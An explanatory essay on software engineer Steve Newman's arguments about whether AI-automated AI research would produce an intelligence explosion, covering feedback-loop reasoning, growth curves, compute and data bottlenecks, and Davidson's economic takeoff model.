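# Steve Newman on whether automated AI research leads to explosive progress

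## Steve Newman and the question of takeoff speed

Steve Newman is a Californian software engineer who writes *Second Thoughts*, a newsletter about artificial intelligence. Since 2023 he has argued that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, may bring a sudden surge of progress but is not guaranteed to. Researchers disagree widely about how long the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would last. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, predicted a jump within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Newman (2023) quoted and disputed this prediction in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. Others expect a takeoff of several years, or a fizzle, in which each round of self-improvement yields less than the last and progress slows.

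AI has already begun to speed up AI research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI help with coding, though with substantial uncertainty, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It is still unclear whether such gains build on one another.

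### An engineer outside the labs

Newman learned to program in 1975, he writes in *About This Blog*, and has started companies for most of his working life. The best known is Writely, which Google bought and turned into Google Docs. At Google Newman led the technical work on a database that spanned several regions, and he later founded Scalyr, which the security company SentinelOne acquired in 2021. He left in early 2023. The day OpenAI announced GPT-4, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Steve Newman*, he "fell down the AI rabbit hole", and he was soon writing about it in a newsletter called *Am I Stronger Yet?*

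Much of his caution comes from this history. In the comments on his 2023 essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Newman, posting as snewman, summed up most of his reservations about takeoff in one rule, "everything is always harder and always takes longer than you think". The rule is a good one for people who ship software, but it is a weaker guide to a trend that already reflects years of unexpected difficulty. Newman agreed that it does not apply to forecasts made by extending a curve.

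Newman wrote in a footnote to the 2023 essay that he was not close to anyone at the leading AI labs, and that he based his low opinion of coding assistants as a way to speed up AI research mainly on his general experience as an engineer. He also cited a contrary report from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that several machine-learning researchers already found such tools meaningfully useful.

The distance has shrunk since. In 2025 he co-founded the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a nonprofit that brings together people who disagree about AI and writes up what they know. In Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, he complained that some forecasters placed transformative AI three years away and others, equally qualified, thirty, and that he could not tell how the two views fit together. The newsletter took its present name at the same time, to signal that it would weigh other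 people's first reactions rather than rush to publish its own.

The institute's main event is The Curve, a conference in Berkeley that Newman's co-founder Rachel Weinberg started in 2024. Many of its guests expect a faster takeoff than Newman has argued for. Pariser (2026) reports in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that most of the people he talked to at the October 2026 meeting thought AI would begin to build its successors in earnest within three to six months. This is one visitor's impression of a selected crowd, though the crowd included many lab employees.

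Newman also helped write *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), which reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with staff from the leading companies. But he said in *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall* (2026), an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, that he still had no feel for what goes into making the models better. He guessed that perhaps a thousand people in the world could explain it well, and that most of them are not free to do so.

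### Good's intelligence explosion

Newman disputes an idea that dates to 1964, when I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote a paper about an ultraintelligent machine, his term for one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good was not only giving a warning, since he opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, as the blogger jefftk (2026) points out in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

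Good described one step and did not spell out how it repeats. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) does so in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: a first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and because each is better than the last at intellectual work in general, it is also better at building the next. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing nearly all the work with some AI help to AI doing all of it, including loops whose gains soon run out.

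Good's "unquestionably" fails at that last inclusion. In a reply to a reader, snewman supposed that a future model called GPT-8 has an IQ of 180. Ten million copies of it design GPT-9, which has an IQ of 190, and ten million copies of GPT-9 design GPT-10, which reaches 195. If the gain keeps halving, the next models reach 197.5 and 198.75, and the sequence never passes 200. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good said, but there is no explosion. The numbers are invented and IQ is a poor scale for software, but the example only has to be possible to refute "unquestionably". Whether a loop explodes depends on how much research each further improvement requires, compared with how much extra research the last improvement makes possible. Good's argument contains no premise about that ratio.

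### Three questions that people run together

A good deal of the quarrel about takeoff comes from people answering different questions.

In 2026 Newman told Cognitive Revolution that one could tell a story in which AI was a year away from matching human researchers at improving AI, and another in which some obscure part of the job took much longer to automate. He wondered, for instance, what a developer with years of experience knows about building training exercises for a model that a junior developer does not.

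Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves after it matches human researchers, and an early date for that milestone does not settle it. AI could match researchers in 2028 and then improve steadily for a decade, or match them only in 2045 and leap ahead in the following six months. Definitions of takeoff also differ. In the economic model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023, takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily do 100%, which is about where Yudkowsky's takeoff begins. Their forecasts of how long takeoff will last therefore cover different periods and are not rival estimates of the same one.

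Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how soon the world outside the labs would change. Some thought it obvious that a system able to run AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected a lag, and its length would depend on two things. One is sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to pick up something new. The other is the need for serial experimentation, which is trial and error where each test must finish before anyone can design the next. Even a system that was brilliant at writing training code could not move quickly into medicine or manufacturing if it needed a mass of data from each field rather than a handful of examples.

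The workshop report also describes a case in which the second and third answers diverge completely. In that case, research speeds up enormously inside a few companies, with almost no visible effect outside them until the resulting systems are deployed all at once.

Newman's open questions are mostly about the world outside AI research. Besides asking what AI research requires, he asks whether skill at coding and mathematics would carry over to marketing, teaching or managing a team, and whether robotics still needs decades of work. He compares robots to self-driving cars, which arrived only after decades of over-optimistic predictions, even though a car has about as many degrees of freedom as one finger and can always pull over and stop. He cannot rule out that a superintelligence would solve robotics quickly anyway, but he does not think anyone has shown that it would.

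### What goes into AI progress

AI progress depends on several inputs, and a self-improving AI supplies some of them much more readily than others. Newman lists thinking, training data, the computation used to train models, and the computation used to run them. In the dispute over takeoff speed, it helps to treat the computation researchers use for experiments as a separate input.

Research labour is the thinking that goes into research. Toner and colleagues divide it between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas should get chips, and research engineers, who write code, watch runs, fix bugs and build datasets. In early 2026, AI was most useful for the engineering work. Research labour is the input that automation multiplies, because a lab can start another copy of a model wherever it has the chips to run one.

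Training compute is the computation used to produce a finished model. Experiment compute is the chips and time available for testing research ideas beforehand. AI may make research labour plentiful, but experiment compute would still be scarce. A lab with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments has 100 chips per researcher. If it adds 99,000 AI researchers and no chips, it has one chip per researcher. The lab may generate ideas a hundred times faster, but it can't test more of them than before unless the new researchers find ways to learn more from smaller tests.

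The data a model learns from consists of human writing, the output of other models, and simulated tasks on which the model practises and gets a score. Newman expects human writing to help less as AI approaches human level, because it contains few examples of better-than-human work. But one company employee at the 2025 workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have built alone. AI can therefore add to the supply of data as well as use it. It is harder to say how much AI-generated data is good enough to improve a more capable model, and this is one of the things Newman says he would like an insider to explain.

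The feedback loop can also include chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes one loop in which AI improves chip design and another in which robots build and run the chip factories and mine the materials. Both would loosen the limit on compute, but as snewman told a commenter who raised the point, they would be slower than a software loop because a new generation of factory equipment takes far longer to design and install than a new model takes to train.

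### Three shapes of growth

"Explosion" can mean several kinds of curve. Ord starts from the equation that most recent models of the loop share. Let A stand for the capability of AI, and let its rate of change be

dA/dt = k × A^p

where k is a constant and the power p says how strongly present capability feeds further gains. When p equals 1, growth is exponential and each doubling takes as long as the one before. When p is greater than 1, doublings come faster and faster, and the curve heads for a vertical line at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. An S-curve needs an extra term that hardly matters at first and dominates later, as overcrowding does in an animal population.

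The difference is easiest to see in how long each doubling takes. In the table below, all three quantities start at 1. The middle column follows the equation with p equal to 2, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Capability goes from | Exponential | Faster than exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12.2 months |
| 2 to 4 | 12 months | 6 months | 12.4 months |
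| 4 to 8 | 12 months | 3 months | 12.7 months |
| 8 to 16 | 12 months | 1.5 months | 13.6 months |
| 16 to 32 | 12 months | 0.75 months | 15.7 months |
| 32 to 64 | 12 months | 0.4 months | 23.0 months |
| 64 to 128 | 12 months | 0.2 months | never |

The times in the middle column approach a total of 24 months as rows are added, so the equation gives infinite capability two years after the start. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally. The equation describes some stretch of the curve, and a factor it leaves out will become dominant before the two years are up.

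He also shows that growth can outrun every exponential and still have no such date. A quantity that squares itself each year goes 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, but it is finite in every year. A singularity requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero, and the inputs can prevent that. If building and testing a new model always takes at least three months, and each new model is twice as capable as the last, the times in the middle column stop shrinking at the third row. Growth from then on is exponential, though still fast, at sixteenfold a year. Such a limit rules out infinite growth, but most of what people fear or hope for from an explosion would still be possible.

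In the right-hand column, the S-curve stays within a month of the exponential for its first three doublings, and nobody measuring real AI systems could tell the two apart from so little data. AI progress will level off eventually, as every real process does, but that doesn't rule out an explosion first. Progress would follow an S-curve whether the ceiling were twice human ability or a million times human ability, and the higher ceiling leaves room for a very long explosion before progress levels off.

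Newman does not claim to know which of these curves AI will follow. He thinks an explosion is possible but not inevitable, and in 2023 he wrote that he had "not attempted to produce a concrete estimate of takeoff speed". By 2026 he found it harder to say with confidence that an explosion was not close, but he still gave no numerical estimate.

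## Reasoning from feedback loops and rough estimates

### The company that never took over the world

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* opens with a parable about a factory. The owner hires engineers, who find cheaper ways to make the product. The savings raise profits, which pay for more engineers, and within fifty years the company is colonising other planets. Writing on the forum LessWrong, snewman calls the story silly, since companies do reinvest their profits in research and none has ever grown like this.

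He explains why with an example. A firm that spends $10 million a year on making widgets pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the firm needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. On its own, the example describes a feedback loop that is slow but still works. The research returns 6% a year, and an owner who could keep reinvesting at that rate would double the annual savings about every twelve years, though they could never exceed the $10 million the firm spends. The result also depends heavily on scale. A firm that spent $1 billion a year on the same widgets would recover its $5 million in two months. The example gives no way to estimate the corresponding return for AI research.

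Newman also gives real examples of feedback loops. Teachers learn from other teachers, and engineers design chips with software that runs faster on better chips, yet neither teaching nor chips have improved without limit. In evolution, a fitter species has more members and so more chances of a useful mutation, and evolution even acts on the mutation rate.

These cases show that a feedback loop need not explode, but they are poor evidence about where AI would level off. Each loop leaves some important part unimproved. Better teaching doesn't change the pupils' brains, and progress from faster design tools is still limited by human engineers and factories. In AI research, the loop would improve the researcher. A limit can also arrive late, as with chips, where transistor counts kept doubling for decades before the pace slowed. When a commenter objected that companies stop growing for reasons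 of their own, such as antitrust law and layers of management, Newman replied that he was claiming only that a loop can level off.

### A million virtual researchers

To estimate how much labour automation would add, Newman starts with partial automation. If AI can do half the tasks in AI research, the staff can all work on the other half, which is roughly like doubling their number. If AI can do 90%, the effect is like having ten times the staff. In general, automating a share f of the work effectively multiplies the staff by 1/(1 − f), provided AI does its share at negligible cost and everyone it frees can do the remaining work.

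Newman doubts that they can. The remaining tasks may be the most sophisticated ones, which only senior researchers can do. He also worries that people who give up the low-level work will lose touch with how the systems behave, and that their judgment will suffer. A simple calculation shows how much this matters, if the staff start out evenly spread over the work:

| Share of work automated | All freed staff can move | Half can move | One in ten can move |
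|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the staff | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 50.5 times | 10.9 times |

If half of a lab's people can move, the lab keeps about half of the gain, so the objection is serious only if hardly any of them can move.

At 100% the formula gives infinity, and the limit becomes the number of AI workers a lab has enough chips to run. Newman estimates that number from ChatGPT, which reportedly had about 100 million users in 2023. He supposes a lab gives AI research twice the computing power ChatGPT used, enough for 200 million users. If each user keeps the system busy for one minute a day, the 200 million minutes of work, spread over the 1,440 minutes in a day, come to about 140,000 sessions running at any moment. A human-level researcher would need more computing power than a chatbot session, but the lab would also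 have more chips by then, and Newman assumes the two cancel out.

The 140,000 AI workers run around the clock, so each works about four times a person's hours, and together they do the work of 560,000 people. Newman raises the total to perhaps a million to allow for better focus and faster communication. He compares this with 10,000 human contributors, half at the leading lab and half elsewhere, and arrives at a factor of 100.

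The numbers are, as he says, "very handwavy". If a human-level researcher needed ten times as much computing power as he assumes, the factor would be 10. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that the company has the capacity for tens of millions of digital workers, which would push the factor past 1,000. But they counted workers only for the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do.

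Newman expects the effect to be gradual because AI will not reach human level at every research task at once. But under his own formula, automating the first 90% of the work multiplies labour by ten, and automating the last 10% multiplies it by ten again. So even if AI takes over tasks at a steady pace, most of the extra labour arrives near the end.

### What a hundredfold workforce would achieve

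Automated researchers would have to share the existing supply of chips. Newman cites an estimate that staff account for 18% of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing all of them with free AI would pay for at most about a fifth more hardware. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research, so additional researchers would be competing for most of the same computing power.

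Ideas also get harder to find. Newman illustrates this with Wright's law, a pattern in aircraft manufacturing. Each time the total number of planes ever built doubled, the labour needed per plane fell by 20%, so each further 20% cut took twice as much experience as the one before. A hundredfold increase in experience, or between six and seven doublings, would cut the labour per plane to about 23% of its starting level. If AI research followed the same curve, a hundred times as much accumulated work would make it a little over four times as efficient. AI software may improve much faster than aircraft production did, and the essay contains no measurement of the rate.

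Newman's most speculative headwind is a limit on intelligence itself. He notes that rockets could hardly reach orbit from a somewhat larger planet. Thinking far above the human level may be similarly difficult, because the facts to keep in mind multiply and the connections between them get subtler. A commenter who then worked at OpenAI saw no reason to believe this. He or she also said the limit might not matter, because a million copies of a system that matched the best human in every field, each thinking a hundred times faster, would in practice be a superintelligence.

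Newman forecast that human-level AI researchers would have an effect somewhere between doubling the pace of progress for several years and not speeding it up at all. In the second case, the extra labour would only sustain the existing pace for longer, as extreme ultraviolet lithography, an exotic way of printing finer circuits, has done for chips. He ruled out an explosion at this stage but left the question open for AI researchers well above human level. They might have ideas as important as deep learning and get more out of each small experiment, and AI might then accelerate within months or years. Or the growing difficulty of making progress might outweigh these advantages, and AI would stall at a modestly superhuman level.

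The OpenAI employee agreed that compute would be a bottleneck but expected a much larger speedup. The employee guessed that colleagues would make progress on their research about ten times as fast if they had AI that was as good as they were and a hundred times faster. Both expected a hundredfold increase in thinking to give far less than a hundredfold increase in progress. They disagreed over whether progress would be closer to two or ten times as fast, and neither had data to settle it.

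### Data that AI makes for itself

Newman also worried that human writing was becoming less valuable as training data. He expected progress in generative AI to flatten out well short of superhuman ability until developers added abilities such as memory and iterative exploration. The OpenAI employee answered that clever people generate their own training data, as mathematicians do when they learn from one another's proofs, and that a community of AI systems could do the same.

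DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero set a precedent in 2017. It learned Go by playing itself millions of times, without using any human games. Scientific American recounts that it then defeated the versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best human players. Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who has won.

Developers have since found language-model tasks with equally clear results. They train models on these tasks with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a successful attempt. A program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, so nobody has to show the model a solution. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this as a way to turn computing power into data, because the lab runs many attempts, keeps the good ones and trains on them. The method works only if the model already has some chance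 of succeeding, so labs also buy enormous numbers of worked examples from human experts.

The method has greatly improved models at mathematics and software engineering, and they have solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Where a program could check the answer, progress continued even after useful human writing ran out. Developers supplied the exploration that Newman thought was missing by adding it to language models.

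It is less clear how far the gains spread. Toby Ord recalls in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that when DeepMind trained a system on one Atari game, it usually became worse at learning another. He expects reinforcement learning to make models much better at the tasks labs choose, but to add less of the broad ability they got from reading about everything. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he also calculated that it typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this ratio is based on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

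Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) contains a weaker form of Newman's worry. Below the level of top experts, a lab can get good data from people and existing software. Above it, AI has to construct examples better than any that exist, which is harder. Forethought concludes that this would slow an explosion without stopping it, because every step would be lengthened by about the same factor. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the slowdown factor doubled from one step to the next, the three could take 12 months each, and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives a reason to expect a constant factor, but nobody has yet been able to measure it.

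### One bit a month

In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 post in his newsletter, Newman discusses how AI models learn from practice. Labs train models by letting them attempt tasks and adjusting them after each success or failure. Each attempt gives roughly one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. That is tolerable when an attempt takes a few minutes, but a model learning to manage month-long projects would get one bit a month.

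Ord estimated how much less a model can learn from pass-or-fail results than from text. A model learning from text predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and late in training it can gain about three bits of information from each. An agent working on a long task may produce a million tokens before it gets a pass-or-fail result worth at most one bit, so it has about a millionth as much to learn from for the same computation. An attempt yields the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it yields about 0.47 bits, and at 99% about 0.08. Pass-or-fail results therefore become less informative just when a developer wants to make a good system reliable.

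These figures are upper limits on the information available, and models do not learn in proportion to them. As Ord says, knowing whether a plan worked may be worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. AI may finish in an afternoon a project that takes a person a month, and a lab can run thousands of copies at once and collect thousands of bits. For software, then, the problem is largely cost. The problem is much worse when a project takes a month because customers or chemical reactions take that long to respond.

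Developers can also extract more than one bit from an attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used the error messages from failed programs. Their method shows the model its own failed attempt and the error message, then measures how likely the model would now be to write each token. Where these probabilities differ from the original ones, training shifts the model towards the new ones, so one failure can correct many separate choices. On a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% with the standard method, and it matched the standard method's final score with a quarter of the attempts.

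That gain is useful but tiny compared with a gap of a million to one. The tasks were also short and came with unusually good feedback, such as error messages that point to the faulty line, which people don't get when a business strategy fails.

Another way round the problem is to split a long project into short tasks and give each to a separate agent. Newman objects that this loses much of what a person learns while working. When he finishes one part of a large program, he may also have found a handy way to test it, or had a small doubt about the design that, together with twenty others, will make him rethink the whole approach. An agent whose memory disappears at the end of its task can pass on only what it recognised as worth writing down.

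### How much practice AI needs

This would matter less if AI could learn from a few attempts. Newman points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to driving on motorways and in snow. Patel makes a similar comparison for language. A person takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as many.

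*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that most of this gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager starts driving lessons with nearly two decades of experience with moving objects, roads and other people. The essay cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders or monsters. Players needed more than twenty minutes to finish the disguised game, compared with under two minutes for the ordinary version.

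Prior experience clearly explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours, and that if one existed, somebody would have used it. Patel adds that a fully trained model still needs far more practice than an educated person to learn another skill.

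Newman also doubted that models could learn new ideas from examples in their prompt. He cited ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles that require working out a rule from very little information. In August 2025 some models scored well on its first version but struggled with the second and third. A year later Forethought judged that learning from the prompt was already much more efficient and flexible than training a model from scratch, though it still had large weaknesses. Learning a job this way over several months is a separate problem, and Newman thinks it would take something closer to human memory, which people constantly sort and consolidate.

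### Why other fields could lag behind

A company may still be able to automate its own research even if its models learn slowly. It can record every experiment and code change on its own computers, turn them into practice tasks and often check the results within hours. Patel notes that even very inefficient training can be worthwhile, because the company trains a model once and then uses it billions of times.

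The company has no such advantage for tasks outside its own operations. It lacks what Toner and colleagues call "last-mile" data, the large volume of real-world data that a model may need before it performs a particular task well. A model trained for AI research would also be slowed in fields where even the best experts must run experiments one after another because they cannot find the answer by reasoning alone. Simulations and automated laboratories could shorten these delays, but it is uncertain how many fields they will suit.

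Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that more efficient learning would help much, because for most jobs the relevant data does not exist. The internet has plenty of writing about management but few step-by-step records of managers' work. Programming is an exception, because the code is itself the work. Reed also doubts that AI confined to a data centre could tell whether it was improving. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

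Forethought expects automated researchers to get past this by inventing a learning method as efficient as a person's. A method developed on digital tasks should carry over to physical ones, just as the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Gathering the data would then be quick. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months would yield more than 300 years of experience per occupation. Many companies would refuse to share such data at first, but Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, better algorithms produce ever faster progress on a fixed stock of chips.

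The recordings would help more with last-mile data than with serial experimentation. Three hundred years of experience gathered in parallel over four months would show only the consequences that appear within those four months. The recordings would show how a thousand engineers design a battery, but not whether it still works after ten years. If a product needs six successive rounds of testing and each takes six months, testing will take three years, however many researchers are available. A much better researcher might need only two rounds, or replace some rounds with simulations. The lag could therefore be short in accounting, where a computer can check much of the work immediately, and long in medicine, where trials have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill.

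## Economic models of self-improving AI

Newman's rough estimates leave open how much research each further improvement in AI would need. Economists have a standard way to model this, and in 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a detailed version for AI. A commenter on Newman's LessWrong essay recommended Davidson's report. Newman read much of it and replied by listing the points on which he was more cautious.

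### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson started from Biological Anchors, an earlier forecast that compared the computation needed to train a human-level AI with the computation developers could afford. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that he added feedback loops because AI will start to help with AI research before it can do all of the work. In the model, companies buy more chips and train larger systems, which can do a larger share of cognitive tasks. Those systems then help people improve chips and software, which makes the next system more capable.

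The model measures progress in units of computation. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Davidson assumed that, with 2020 algorithms, about 10^36 arithmetic operations would be enough to train an AI that could do every cognitive task.

His median forecast was that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. He guessed that superintelligence would follow less than a year later. He also put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at about 65%, and expected that such an explosion would make software 100 to 1,000 times as efficient before the acceleration stopped.

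That leaves about 35% for no such explosion, so Davidson agreed with Newman that one is not inevitable.

### When the doublings speed up

The 65% depends on r, the returns to software research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research input to date doubles.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency also needs more research. By the definition of r, the cumulative total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last. The work gets done at twice the speed, and the time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is

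2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. When r is 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, and progress fizzles. (In the growth equation dA/dt = k × A^p, this makes p equal to 2 − 1/r, so r and p pass 1 together.)

The table shows ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, if the first takes a year.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
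|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 57 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 0.5 months | 3.3 years |

An r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but not necessarily that it is fast. At an r of 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes more than six years if the first doubling takes twelve months, and about six months if the first doubling takes one month. The speed of progress when AI takes over the research therefore matters as much as r does.

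Newman restated his argument in these terms, telling another commenter that an upward spiral depends on r and that obstacles such as the shortage of useful human data might lower r while AI passes through the human level.

### Newman's exchange over the model

In his reply, Newman called his views and Davidson's "mostly compatible" and himself the more conservative of the two. One reason was that companies would have to keep reorganising projects and working habits as AI took over more tasks, whereas Davidson's model assumes that people move to new work without delay. The model also leaves out data, which Newman expected to slow progress. He added that security would become a heavier burden as AI gained strategic importance. For the same reasons, he expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take longer than Davidson expected, though he could not say how much longer.

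The commenter who then worked at OpenAI agreed about the delays, but thought they would mostly slow the wider economy and the chip industry. The commenter expected AI research to speed up first, and thought that was enough to make AI dangerous. The commenter wanted to see a version of the model in which people whose work AI takes over do not move to other tasks at all, but doubted it would change the conclusion much.

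The commenter expected progress at 10 to 1,000 times the pace of 2023, even with limited compute. They argued that labour can partly replace compute, and can do so much better when the researchers think 10 or 100 times as fast as people. Better researchers would speed progress further, since the best scientists seem to achieve more in a year than very good ones do in a lifetime. This estimate was an insider's intuition, and its wide range shows how uncertain it was.

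Newman had also complained that the model ignored the computation used for training. The commenter replied that training computation was the model's most prominent variable. Newman called his error "a big miss on my part" and explained that he had skimmed the introduction and taken the references to biological anchors to mean the computation a brain performs while it thinks. The commenter did agree with his objection that the model leaves out data.

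Newman also noted, against his own caution, that the model may underestimate the effect of software improvements if it treats each one as simply more copies of the same AI, because one AI with an IQ of 300 might be worth a very large number with an IQ of 150. On the other side, the commenter expected takeoff to be slowed mainly by people choosing to go more slowly, some from needless caution and some because they correctly saw the danger, whereas Davidson's model describes how fast developers could go if they raced.

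### More researchers on the same chips

The simple calculation with r assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research. If they also need chips for experiments, they may not. Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution is constant:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour and Y is the pace of software progress, all set to 1 at the start. Compute and labour each have a weight of one half. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute, is 1/(1−ρ). When it is below 1, the pace of progress has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise.

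The next table applies the formula to Newman's factor of 100. He did not use the formula, and the equal weights are an assumption.

| Elasticity | ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 0 | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 times | no ceiling |

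Newman guesses that human-level AI researchers might at most double the pace of progress, which fits an elasticity of about 0.5. The OpenAI employee's tenfold speedup fits an elasticity of 1.

In a post that Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion. It knew of no good estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital for AI research, so it used an estimate of 0.7 that the economists Oberfield and Raval had made for American manufacturing. With a value that low, Epoch AI argued, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

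Davidson replied that factories are a poor guide to AI research. In studies like this one, the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Elasticity estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new methods that suit the inputs they have, and AI researchers might do the same within weeks. Davidson also finds the implied ceilings on progress hard to believe. At an elasticity of 0.7, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software improve six times as fast as today, although they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the code.

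The last argument is partly circular, because a sceptic who believes in the bottleneck will also believe in a low ceiling. Davidson acknowledges this and thinks this line of reply deserves exploring. His other arguments give good reasons to distrust a figure from manufacturing, but they do not supply a better one. His own best guess is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, or an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He says the exact value within that range matters little early in an explosion. With a thousand times the labour, though, the formula gives a pace of about 10 at one end of the range and 32 at the other.

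### Two estimates that contradict each other

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected figures on staff, wages, chips and chip prices at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over that period. A company that can easily use one in place of the other should respond by buying much more compute per researcher, and these companies did. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which is high enough that compute would hardly be a bottleneck.

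They then repeated the calculation, assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, but the companies kept paying for them instead of relying more on labour, so the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers is useless without also adding large experiments.

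Whitfill and Wu lean slightly towards the second result. They had to guess much of the data, and they used one report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company's research computing was a fixed proportion of its training computing. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which affects the second estimate most. One reader calculated that their data put OpenAI's research computing at about $30 million, when the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. The error would not bias the estimates if it were the same proportion every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

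The contradiction shows that the disagreement is about how large experiments must be to be useful. When software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, and twice as many AI researchers. Because both inputs grow, an explosion is possible even if neither can replace the other. One of the two researchers accepted this point when a reader raised it. But if useful experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, better software does not let the lab run more of them, because the largest models grow too.

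Davidson argues that large experiments are not essential to algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen, yet progress has not slowed. The argument is strong, but the number of researchers rose over the same years and may have made up for having fewer experiments.

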